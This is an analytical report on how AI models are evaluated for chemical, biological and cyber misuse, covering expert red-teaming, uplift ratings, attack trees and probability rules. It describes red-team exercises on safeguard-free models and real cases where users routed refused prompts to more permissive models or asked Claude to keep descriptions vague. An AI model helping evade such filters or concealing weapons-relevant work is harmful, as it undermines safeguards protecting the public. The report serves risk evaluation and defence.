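| Claude Mythos 5.1, team exercise | Five PhD-level biologists, paired with experts in using language models | 16 hours | Graders couldn't reliably tell specialists' work from generalists' |
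| GPT-6.2 Astra, search for new threat ideas | Two experts in pandemic science | Not stated | Weak at creative or novel scenarios |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, two team exercises | 16 participants in each | 16 hours | Strong at literature review and computation, poor at judging novelty |

The expert probing matters mainly for the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. The lower threshold covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. As a precaution, Anthropic already treats its strongest models as though they have crossed the lower one.

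In the red-teaming for Mythos 5.1, experts used a version of the model without safeguards to develop catastrophic scenarios. They rated the scenarios for uplift, from 0 to 4, and for feasibility, from 0 to 3. An uplift score of 0 meant the model provided nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 meant it provided rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave a median uplift score of 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but the third gave it 0. The experts considered most of the scenarios largely feasible.

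They praised the model's logistics and research summaries. But the model kept returning to the same design, got scale wrong by a factor of ten or more, and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic decided that such weaknesses kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

The cards omit basic facts about how much effort went into the probing. Anthropic's text doesn't give the number of biology experts or the hours spent on red-teaming. A chart has one dot for each rating, so readers can count the ratings but not the hours. The OpenAI passage that Turner quotes gives the number of experts but not how long they worked. This makes the verdicts hard to weigh, because two experts finding nothing in an afternoon is much less reassuring than two experts finding nothing in a month.

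Some system cards may not include expert probing. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model specialised in biology, lists eight biological and chemical evaluations in its table of contents. All eight appear to be predefined tasks.

### What testers find without a list

Open-ended probing is most valuable when it finds a failure that nobody had thought to test for. While trying out GPT-4o's speech feature, red-teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked to. OpenAI then built safeguards and tests for the problem. An evaluator listing the risks of a speech model might well have included impersonation on request, but probably not unprompted imitation.

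Testers can also carry on a conversation as a real user would. Anthropic's red-teamers noticed that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it, then readily revised the plans. People who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors. A test with one question and one marked answer would have recorded only the overconfident first plan. Vaccaro and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of red-teaming, also argue that fixed benchmarks can't capture harms that develop over a long exchange.

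A single example of a model giving expert-level help in a field is also enough to refute its developer's claim that it can't. The tester doesn't need a random sample of questions or a theory of how an attack would unfold.

Probing has become more important as models have begun to outscore human experts on fixed tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which human experts averaged 0.221. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an OpenAI model that outscored every human expert on all four of the group's knowledge benchmarks, and SecureBio's scientists also probed that model by hand. The experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 found that it had few new ideas and poor strategic judgement, though someone who saw only its test scores might expect it to perform like a world-class scientist.

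The blog post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* criticizes the shift from formal tests to "vibe checks" in assessments of novel weapons, but attributes it to models maxing out the formal tests and to the tests' lack of precision. Anthropic, for example, plans to drop an automated biology test whose grading can reject valid solutions and pass ones that wouldn't work. An exact score on such a test isn't much better than an expert's opinion, even if that opinion is subjective.

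Even so, fixed tests can catch important problems. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model with its external biological filters switched off. This variant rarely refused requests on one benchmark of harmful requests, although earlier models had refused under similar conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio called this its most consequential finding. A red-teamer might also have noticed the missing refusals, but the benchmark made the change from earlier models easy to see.

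### The trouble with finding nothing

The result of a probing session depends on both the model and the tester. If the two favourable chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3 for uplift, as their description of the model suggests, the three scores were 3, 3 and 0, with a median of 3. A fourth expert who also gave a 0 would have lowered the median to 1.5. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the sceptic asked worse questions, worked in a field where the model was weaker or had higher standards. Expert red-teaming of a much earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also reached mixed conclusions, according to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*.

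*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees that the model probably doesn't cross the higher threshold. But it objects that the decision depends too heavily on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten people, and urges Anthropic to recruit more experts, which would make the ratings less sensitive to one person's opinion.

Even with more experts, open-ended probing would have no denominator, because there is no complete list of possible attacks to compare the attempts with. Suppose a safe has a faulty lock that opens on 1% of attempts. A tester who makes 100 independent attempts has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of never seeing it open. With 300 attempts the chance falls to about 5%, so a tester who failed every time could be fairly confident that the lock opens on fewer than 1% of attempts. But this works only if the attempts are typical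 of what thieves would try, and 300 attempts on the lock would not find a weakness in the hinges.

In open-ended probing, testers choose each question in light of the previous answers, and nobody defines the full set of questions they could have asked. If they find ten failures in 100 conversations, the model's failure rate in ordinary use isn't necessarily 10%, because they were looking for weak spots. If they find none, the true rate might be close to zero, or they might have spent the whole time on a single method of attack.

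A negative verdict is stronger if the testers have seen the model fail in specific ways. Anthropic's experts failed to get a brilliant idea out of Mythos 5.1, and they also saw it make the same sorts of mistakes repeatedly, which is evidence of a real limitation. But another user might find a way around that limitation. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold, but expects that someone will eventually overcome these models' failures, and doubts that Anthropic's method will detect this in advance. Mowshowitz also wants to know what score would have met the threshold. Without a stated score, a small improvement can always be dismissed as too little to matter.

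Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teamers stop once harmful content appears and rarely compare the model with ordinary tools. Anthropic's recent procedure partly addresses these complaints. The company's experts now develop whole scenarios, and the bottom of the uplift scale is what textbooks and a simple search provide. But the experts still estimate the uplift themselves, and nobody tries to develop the same scenario with only a search engine.

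Vaccaro and colleagues also criticize red-teaming for taking place in private and producing terse summaries that nobody can reproduce. But full publication could be dangerous. OpenAI withheld the findings from its GPT-6.2 exercise because they might draw attention to harmful ideas. The *Review* suggests a reasonable compromise, in which an outside assessor sees the private evidence and publishes conclusions about the risk. The *Review* found no sign that Anthropic had arranged this for the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1.

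In OpenAI's own account of red-teaming, Ahmad and colleagues say the method is no panacea, citing a critique by Feffer and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* Ahmad and colleagues recommend using it alongside automated tests and outside assessments, with thresholds set by someone other than the developer. They also warn that the work is expensive, can harm testers psychologically, and goes out of date when the model changes.

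Their most troubling point is that as a model improves, testers need more knowledge to judge its answers. Anthropic already reports that Mythos 5.1 makes mistakes that only people with significant expertise can catch. Testers also have little time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report 18 days later, whereas Anthropic's 2023 project took six months.

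Probing may also be hard to extend beyond chatbots. Smith and colleagues, at the British think tank CLTR, consider specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins. These tools take different kinds of input and require considerable technical skill, so a team that can test one may not be able to test another. Testing can also create dangerous information. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend first assessing such tools through the scientific literature and expert interviews, and red-teaming them only if important questions remain.

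### Giving testers a topic or a role

In semi-structured probing, evaluators fix part of the exercise and let testers choose their own questions. They might specify a topic, a type of attacker, a time limit or a way of scoring the results. To test a safe, for example, they could tell someone to act as a shop assistant with no special tools and one week to get in, then let that person try anything.

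In OpenAI's GPT-6.2 exercise, two experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to try to obtain sensitive, non-public information about existing and new biological threats. They kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate an adversary with no specialised knowledge who was looking for ideas. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios.

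The role makes the result easier to interpret, because it ties the evidence to a particular kind of attacker, but it also limits what the result can show. When Anthropic's science fellows red-teamed Mythos 5.1, they found that they needed their expertise to frame questions that produced useful information. If GPT-6.2 Astra is similar, the same two experts might have got more useful information from it by asking as experts. Even when experts simplify their prompts, they can't avoid using what they know to decide which answers to pursue.

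Evaluators can also give the same brief to different groups. Anthropic's fellows and the outside experts had similar instructions, but the fellows' plans were only marginally feasible, while most of the experts' scenarios were largely feasible. This fits the idea that the model is more useful to people who already know the subject, but the experts would presumably have written better plans without the model too.

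The team exercises specify more of the task in advance. For Mythos 5.1, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease, a harmless stand-in for weapons research. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists did slightly better overall, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists with the model could largely make up for their lack of expertise. Five teams are too few to establish this firmly. The exercise also didn't measure uplift directly, because no team worked without the model.

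Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. In the Mythos 5.2 exercises on viruses that infect bacteria and on rare earths, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants, respectively, said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 to reproduce work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. These are estimates of how people would do without the model, not measurements. The time savings also apply to plans of doubtful value, since no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

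When teams all attempt the same task, evaluators can report what share of them succeeded, but testers have less freedom to pursue surprises. A team with 16 hours to plan a crop defence has little reason to investigate an odd answer about something else, and an expert playing a novice may have to ignore a lead that only an expert would recognise.

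## Does breaking a goal into steps improve coverage?

Breaking a goal into steps seems to help people find more threats within the area they chose to examine, but it doesn't reliably show them what they left out. The evidence is indirect, because there seems to be no published experiment in which one team tested an AI model using an attack tree while another probed the same model freely. The closest studies compare guided and open red-teaming for social harms, attack trees and another kind of security diagram, or scripted and exploratory testing of ordinary software.

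An evaluation can cover routes well but steps or actors badly. For example, a jeweller might list every way of opening a safe (the routes) but forget that the thief also has to get past the alarm (a step) and might be an employee (an actor).

### Guided and open red-teaming

In January 2024, for *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules in 8,360 conversations. They received a new brief for each conversation, made by filling in a template with random values. The brief named the rule to break, how aggressively to attack and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group. Testers chose their own topic within these limits.

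This is semi-structured probing in which software writes the briefs. It isn't an attack tree, because each brief combines features instead of setting out a sequence of steps. The harms were also social, such as stereotyping, so the results may not carry over to weapons.

To compare coverage, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 of these conversations and similar numbers from three other sources: an earlier red-teaming exercise by Anthropic, a public one at the hacker conference DEF CON, and real users who had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. They used software to sort them all into 20 topics and concluded that "open-ended instructions do not provide broader coverage" than structured ones.

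Their published counts support this less well than the wording suggests. The table gives two rough measures of spread, calculated from those counts.

| Source of conversations | Share in its three commonest topics | Topics with at least 1% of its conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (guided) | 56% | 13 of 20 |
| Anthropic (more open) | 52% | 14 of 20 |
| DEF CON (more open) | 43% | 16 of 20 |
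| Flagged by real users | 55% | 17 of 20 |

On both measures, the guided conversations were slightly more concentrated than either of the open sets, partly because testers focused on race and gender, as the team wanted. The exercises also had different aims and testers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on existing datasets instead of a controlled experiment.

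Their evidence is stronger on control. Testers followed their briefs and spread their attacks evenly across demographic groups, apart from a few for which the team couldn't recruit enough people. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the chatbot produced stereotypes, but testing the two in combination showed that it was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men. An open-ended team might have found an example of this, but would have struggled to show that it was a pattern.

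Both kinds of red-teaming largely missed two topics that real users often flagged. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations those users flagged, and a topic combining image analysis with software made up another 13%. Fewer than 1% of the red-team conversations, guided or open, fell under either topic. Some of this gap is harmless, because users flag plenty of behaviour that isn't dangerous. The guided testers also couldn't upload files. But the result still counts against the idea that either more structure or more freedom will lead testers to the failures that real users run into.

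Weidinger and colleagues expect that specialised experts may find it harder to use their expertise when a brief constrains them, and suggest treating the brief as a starting point in such cases. In a weapons evaluation, a virologist who has to follow a randomly generated instruction may help cover the grid but miss the things a virologist was recruited to notice.

The closest recent follow-up, by a different team, varied only the instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises, each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. The broadest versions named only the kind of harm, the middle ones a subtype, and the most specific ones a particular harm within that subtype. An AI attacker used each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five models,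 for 22,500 attempts in all. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Kind of harm | Broad | Narrower | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions reduced the success rate for two of the three kinds of harm. For physical harm, the drop was steepest on the best-guarded model, from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with either of the other two types. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered refusals that vaguer requests did not. If so, testing a released model on the explicit steps of an attack tree could give a more reassuring result than looser probing. Testing a version without safeguards would mostly avoid this problem.

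A success rate doesn't measure coverage, though, because seventeen successful attacks that exploit one weakness count the same as seventeen that expose different ones. These figures therefore don't show which instructions produced more variety. The attackers were also AI models, not people. The experiment does support the more modest claim that whoever writes the instructions strongly influences what the exercise can find. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms in one area is evidence about the instructions as well as the model. The same applies to an attack tree, which is a long set of instructions.

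### Attack trees against misuse cases

Security researchers have tested attack trees more directly, but they compared them with another type of diagram, the misuse case, and not with free exploration. A misuse case describes how a hostile person might interact with a system, in the same format software designers use to describe ordinary users.

Opdahl and Sindre (2009), in *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification*, ran two experiments with 28 and 35 students. Each student worked alone on two tasks, using an attack tree for one and misuse cases for the other, in varying order. The students found more threats with attack trees, and the advantage was larger in the experiment where they started from nothing than in the one where they received a ready-made diagram of the system's normal uses. They liked the two techniques about equally, and their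 opinions of a technique did not correlate with how well they did with it. An evaluator's feeling that a method is thorough may therefore be a poor guide to whether it is.

*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners in their workplaces. Attack trees again tended to help people find more threats, but misuse cases tended to bring out threats from earlier stages of a system's development. Karpati and colleagues recommend using both.

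These results are the best evidence that trees improve the coverage of routes. They're consistent across students and professionals, but the two papers come from overlapping teams. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) also notes that few studies have compared attack trees with alternatives. A higher count doesn't show what share of the threats people found. If a system has 100 serious weaknesses, people who find 20 instead of 15 still miss 80. The technique with the lower count also found a kind of threat that the other tended to miss.

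Some of the gaps depend on who draws the diagram. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* compared how security experts and graduate students analyzed the same case using a diagram that links the causes of an unwanted event to its consequences. The students found most of the threats the experts had found and added some of their own. Schneier's advice to pass a tree to someone else therefore looks sensible, and that person needn't be more expert than the first.

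### Exploratory and scripted software testing

Research on ordinary software suggests the opposite. In exploratory testing, people try out a program and decide what to do next based on what they see, much as a red-teamer does with an AI model. In scripted testing, they follow test cases that specify the inputs and expected results.

Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2015), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, ran four controlled experiments with 24 practitioners and 46 students. In 90-minute sessions, exploratory testers found significantly more defects than scripted testers. The advantage held across defects of different types, severity and difficulty, and the exploratory testers filed no more false reports than the scripted testers.

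*Defect Detection Efficiency* (Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2007) reports an earlier experiment that was less favourable to exploration. The 79 students tried both methods, and the number of defects they found did not differ significantly. The scripted method took more work overall, though, because the students had to write test cases before the session. Neither experiment suggests that writing the tests down first improves coverage.

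A test case is much more rigid than a leaf in an attack tree, which may specify only a task and leave the tester free to explore it, so research on test cases is weak grounds for abandoning attack trees. The two bodies of research may be compatible if structure helps people decide where to look but a script hinders them once they start looking. No one has tested this explanation on an AI model, but if it is right, it would be better to give red-teamers a branch to explore than a list of prompts.

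Software testers can usually see when a program has crashed or produced the wrong total. But a biosecurity red-teamer who gets a fluent answer about laboratory work may be unable to check whether it's right, so free exploration gives less reliable feedback about where to go next.

### The missing branches

The best-known evidence about omissions comes from *Fault Trees*, in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". People estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

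With the full tree, they put an average of 7.8% under "all other problems". Other groups saw a version with three of the named branches missing. If the people in those groups had noticed, they should have moved the share of the missing branches into "all other problems". The expected figure is easy to work out from the answers to the full tree. When the starting system (19.5%), ignition (14.4%) and vandalism (5.1%) were missing, it was:

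7.8% + 19.5% + 14.4% + 5.1% = 46.8%

The actual figure was 14.0%. When the researchers removed the other three branches instead, the expected figure was 61.1% and the actual figure was 22.7%. People moved only about a sixth of the missing share in the first case and just over a quarter in the second. Most of the rest went to the branches they could still see.

Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, so knowing the subject didn't prevent it. Asking people to consider what the tree had left out helped only partly. Splitting one branch into two also made people think that the problems it covered were more common. An attack tree that lists ten steps for laboratory work and one for avoiding detection could therefore make the laboratory work look more important than it is.

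Later researchers have mostly accepted the effect and argued about its cause. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found it among hospitality managers judging why a restaurant might fail. The traditional explanation, the availability bias of their title, is that people underrate causes that don't come readily to mind.

Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, proposed instead that people broaden the remaining categories to include the missing causes. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system might file a faulty starter under "battery". That person has remembered the problem but put it in a category the experimenters didn't expect.

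Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed a third explanation, that people start by dividing the probability equally among the branches they see, then adjust too little. An equal division would give "all other problems" one seventh (14.3%) in the full tree and one quarter (25%) in a pruned one. People's actual estimates were lower, but they also rose when the tree was pruned.

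The reason matters to an AI evaluator. If experts stretch the remaining categories to cover the missing causes, their estimate of the overall danger might be about right even though the evaluation tests the wrong steps. If they forget the missing causes, their estimate would probably be too low as well. The car experiment can't distinguish these outcomes, because the answers had to add up to 100% no matter what people left out.

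The experiment also doesn't show that people would do better without a tree. Someone probing freely relies on a mental list of possibilities, which may have just as many gaps and which nobody else can inspect. But the experiment does undermine the argument that trees help reviewers spot what is missing, because the mechanics saw the tree laid out and mostly didn't notice the gaps.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

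SaferAI has documented its omissions unusually well. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI chose which cyberattacks to model. The team combined lists of attackers, from hobbyists to the most capable states, economic sectors they might target, and attack types drawn from Rodriguez and colleagues. This gave 560 combinations, which is consistent with multiplying five levels of attacker by the 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure and seven types of attack. SaferAI's companion study of cyber risk models nine scenarios.

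The scenarios cover nine of the 560 combinations, or 1.6%, but that percentage doesn't measure how much of the danger they cover, because many combinations are far-fetched and a few common ones could account for most of the damage. Listing all the combinations first still helps, because a critic can name one that was left out and ask why.

The bias comes from the rules for choosing scenarios. Murray and colleagues favoured combinations that had been common in the past and removed those that seemed unrealistic, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. They then looked for scenarios where AI could make attackers more capable, let them attack more often, or make something new possible. Cybersecurity experts checked the choices. The team concedes that the result leans towards historically common scenarios and could miss new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving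 cars with a new kind of malicious software. They argue that these probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

Evidence from the following year partly supports that judgement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes criminals who used its model Claude to steal passwords, break into companies and demand money. These are familiar crimes that changed mainly in speed and scale. Scenarios based on history would probably have included most of them.

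The same report makes the rule about unrealistic combinations look riskier. It describes an activist using stolen access to AI, several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator, each of whom kept up campaigns against many victims. According to Anthropic, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If AI lets weak attackers do what only strong ones could before, a rule that removes combinations because the attacker is too weak could remove the cases an AI evaluation should be looking for. Murray and colleagues' search for new possibilities partly guards against this, but it finds only the possibilities that someone thinks of.

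Past attacks are a much worse guide in biology because there have been so few. A biological version of the method would have to rely more on what experts consider plausible.

Each scenario also has omissions. To keep its models manageable, SaferAI leaves out steps that would help an attacker but aren't essential, and avoids steps whose outcome would change the attacker's path. These simplifications are reasonable, but attackers do take nonessential steps and change their plans.

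Finer detail can even reduce coverage. Murray and colleagues give the example of asking experts whether a state could break into a target. Experts who answer the question as a whole can draw on a general sense of how often states succeed by any method. If the question is broken into specific methods, their answers will "inevitably miss some real-world possibilities". The team therefore stops splitting a step when the choice of parts would add more error than the split removes. Descriptions of highly detailed evaluation schemes seldom mention this drawback of attack trees.

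A model can account for routes that nobody has listed, as Schneier's patent did with its leaf for an "unknown attack". Murray and colleagues say their models would normally include a similar term, but they set it to zero for simplicity. They therefore calculate as if the listed routes were the only ones, although they acknowledge that others exist.

The team tested whether an expert reviewer would catch mistakes. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for those three, and asked one cybersecurity expert to review the full set. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about wrong numbers, but the mechanics in the car experiment failed to notice omissions. A better test of coverage would remove three steps from a model, or three scenarios from the set, and check whether reviewers noticed.

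### Who turned up in real use

Evaluators can look for gaps they missed in their own trees by comparing the trees with what people try to do with AI. Anthropic's September 2026 report allows a small comparison for biology, because it describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons.

| Type of work | Who was involved | What happened |
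|---|---|---|
| Grant application for research to enhance a virus | An online platform for life scientists, some with military links | Anthropic's filter blocked the requests. The platform later sent refused prompts to more permissive models |
| Planning research on how a virus adapts to new hosts | A researcher with a credible institution | Claude helped for weeks, but the filter confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
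| Grant application for research on how viruses evade immunity | A customer of an account reseller, applying on behalf of a state-linked laboratory | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of natural toxins and software for optimizing them | A researcher in a state-supported programme | The filter mostly didn't intervene |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | A researcher in a national programme | The filter mostly didn't intervene. The researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports |

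Anthropic says these people are all working scientists and doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. Its filter let most of the toxin work through because it was meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons.

Evaluators have considered skilled attackers as well as novices. Several developers' frameworks mention experts or well-resourced teams, and a risk report from Anthropic has a separate threat model for novel chemical and biological weapons. Ackerman and colleagues thought earlier question sets had the opposite problem, too little attention to unskilled attackers. The mismatch is clearest in the safeguards and in the developers' lower thresholds, which cover people with basic training.

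Experts disagree about whether the five cases involve attackers at all. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release and saw in it "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". In Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, says that nobody can determine from the cases what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. The scientists hid their locations, which might suggest secrecy, but they may have done so just to use the best available tool, since Anthropic doesn't offer its service where they work. Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better, although that evidence doesn't rule out Weber's.

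The cases also can't show how common different kinds of user are. All five users were skilled, which shows that such users exist, but Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and it was unlikely to choose a novice whom the filter turned away after two questions. The company also searched 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search covered only activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", so it was very unlikely to find a novice working alone.

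Even so, the cases show some gaps in the usual breakdowns. The scientists wanted help with funding applications, study plans, data analysis and editing. The Frontier Model Forum's six steps, from ideation to amplifying an attack, have no obvious place for winning a grant, although a state-backed programme may depend on it. Evaluators often treat laboratory technique as the main obstacle for novices, but it may be no obstacle to someone who already runs experiments. Adding "expert" to the list of actors therefore isn't enough if the steps below it still describe a novice's problems, and experts may need a different tree.

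The prompts may also need to be different. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A test that uses overt requests for help with a weapon might cover the right step but miss how such a person would ask. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams could learn from cybersecurity, where testers model the goals, resources and habits of particular attackers and imitate them. The paper doesn't test this claim, but the five cases give it some support.

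An attack tree can also miss the use of several models. The operators of the platform that redirected refused prompts treated a refusal from Claude as a reason to try a competitor's model, and they wrote a test that failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude. Developers usually evaluate one model at a time, so a tree for a single model could list every step correctly and still omit that these users got each piece of help from whichever model would give it.

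## How do estimates for single steps combine?

The bottom-up calculation that gave the cost of opening the safe also works for time and skill. But *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* explains that probabilities need an extra assumption, usually that the steps don't affect each other. This is often false for real attacks, and the error can make an attack look either harder or easier than it is.

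### Three rules for probabilities

For steps that must all succeed, the rule is to multiply. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of managing to listen to the safe owner's conversation and, once listening, a 40% chance of getting the owner to say the combination. Eavesdropping then works 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time. In general:

P(all succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

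This is the chain rule of probability, and it's exact whether or not the steps are independent, but the 40% has to be the chance for a thief who is already listening. If the analyst knows only how likely each step is on its own, the result can only be narrowed to a range. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which is about how far an AI agent should trust a conclusion that rests on several claims, gives the limits. The chance that every step succeeds is at most the lowest separate probability, and at least one minus the sum of the steps' chances of failure (or zero, if that is negative). For steps of 50% and 40%, the answer could be anything from 0 to 40%. Ten steps of 90% each multiply to 35%, but without the conditional probabilities the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

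For independent alternatives, the rule is to multiply the chances of failure and subtract the result from one:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

If picking the lock works 20% of the time and cutting the safe open works 30% of the time, a thief who can try both gets in 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of the time. Adding 20% and 30% would give 50%, which double-counts the 6% of cases where both would work.

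SaferAI has a separate "CHOICE" gate for cases where trying one route rules out the others. In its method paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of a data thief who can smuggle data out through a hidden network channel or on an insider's USB stick, but can't switch afterwards because of the risk of exposure. Similarly, a safe might have an alarm that ends the burglary after one failed attempt. The chance of success then depends on how the burglar chooses. One who chooses at random gets in 25% of the time, and one who always chooses cutting gets in 30% of the time. An analyst who used the OR rule by mistake would report 44%.

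Analysts still routinely assume that steps are independent. *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* (2026) rates the likelihood of each leaf on a nine-point scale, then multiplies the ratings below an AND node and divides by nine, so two leaves rated 6 give a 4. According to the paper, analysts can allow for dependence when they choose the leaf values. This works if whoever rates the second leaf knows to assume that the first step has succeeded.

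### The same gain in different places

Suppose a new tool raises the chance of picking the lock from 20% to 40%. The table shows how much the tool helps a thief in five situations. In the last two, the thief has only one attempt and always takes the better route.

| Role of lock-picking | Chance of success before | After | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second step, which works 50% of the time, must follow | 10% | 20% | ×2 |
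| The thief can also try cutting, which works 30% of the time | 44% | 58% | ×1.3 |
| The thief can also try cutting, which works 90% of the time | 92% | 94% | ×1.02 |
| The thief must choose between picking and cutting (30%) | 30% | 40% | ×1.3 |
| The thief must choose between picking and cutting (90%) | 90% | 90% | ×1 |

When an attack requires every step in a chain to succeed, doubling the chance of any one step doubles the chance that the attack succeeds, provided the other conditional probabilities stay the same. When there are alternative routes, improving one helps only in cases where all the others would have failed.

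The steps of a chain differ in how much they can improve. A step that works 90% of the time can improve by at most 11%, while one that works 10% of the time can improve tenfold. If four steps work 90%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time, the whole attack works 3.6% of the time. Perfecting the first step raises that to 4%, and perfecting the last raises it to 36%. The bottleneck for the attack's probability of success is the step most likely to fail, which may not be the step that costs the most.

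Small gains also multiply. A tool that made each of ten steps 10% more likely to succeed would make the whole chain 2.6 times as likely to succeed. An evaluator who judged the steps one at a time might dismiss each gain as too small to matter.

### What a test of one step measures

To test the second step of an attack by itself, evaluators usually have to supply the result of the first, such as a clean recording of the conversation in which the owner mentions the combination. A real thief would have only the recording they managed to make, which might be too muffled to use, so the isolated test overestimates the thief's chance of success at that step.

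Isolated tests can also err in the other direction, because people who get through the first step are probably more capable than the average person who tries it and may do better on the second step than a random group of testers would. These tests can't show which error is larger. To measure the conditional probability, evaluators would need people to continue from their own earlier work, which is one reason for running trials of the whole task.

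*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a general model in which hackers get into a network either by deceiving someone or by exploiting a software weakness, and it combines the probabilities of the two with the OR rule. But in the tests it uses to measure success, AI agents all attack a simulated company network from the same entry point, so that the results are comparable. The measured success rate therefore leaves out the chance of getting in, and the paper acknowledges that its formula for that chance doesn't apply directly to the measured rate.

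The paper also defines each phase's probability as conditional on success in all the earlier ones, so multiplying them is exact. But it says that it neglects correlation between stages and doesn't adjust the probabilities for the type of attacker, so the estimates it multiplies may not be the conditional probabilities that the formula requires.

### Steps that appear more than once

In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Sjouke Mauw and Martijn Oostdijk gave attack trees their standard mathematical meaning. They treated a tree as shorthand for a list of complete attacks, each made up of leaves. Different trees that give the same list should give the same answer. Mauw and Oostdijk showed that the bottom-up calculation has this property if the order and grouping of the children don't matter, and if combining step *x* with "*y* or *z*" gives the same result as choosing between "*x* and *y*"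 and "*x* and *z*".

The cost of the cheapest attack passes the test, because *x* + min(*y*, *z*) = min(*x* + *y*, *x* + *z*). Their counterexample is the cost of defence. A defender can stop one attack by blocking the step that is cheapest to block, so the cost of stopping every attack is calculated by adding up these minimum costs. Suppose an eavesdropper needs a safe's owner to say the combination aloud, and can listen either with a hidden microphone or from the next table. Training the owner to keep quiet costs $500, sweeping for microphones costs $300 and screening off the table costs $400. If the tree puts the two ways of listening under one OR node, the calculated cost of defence is min(500, 300 + 400) = $500. If it lists two complete attacks instead, the calculated cost is min(500, 300) + min(500, 400) = $700. The correct figure is $500, because training the owner once blocks both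 attacks.

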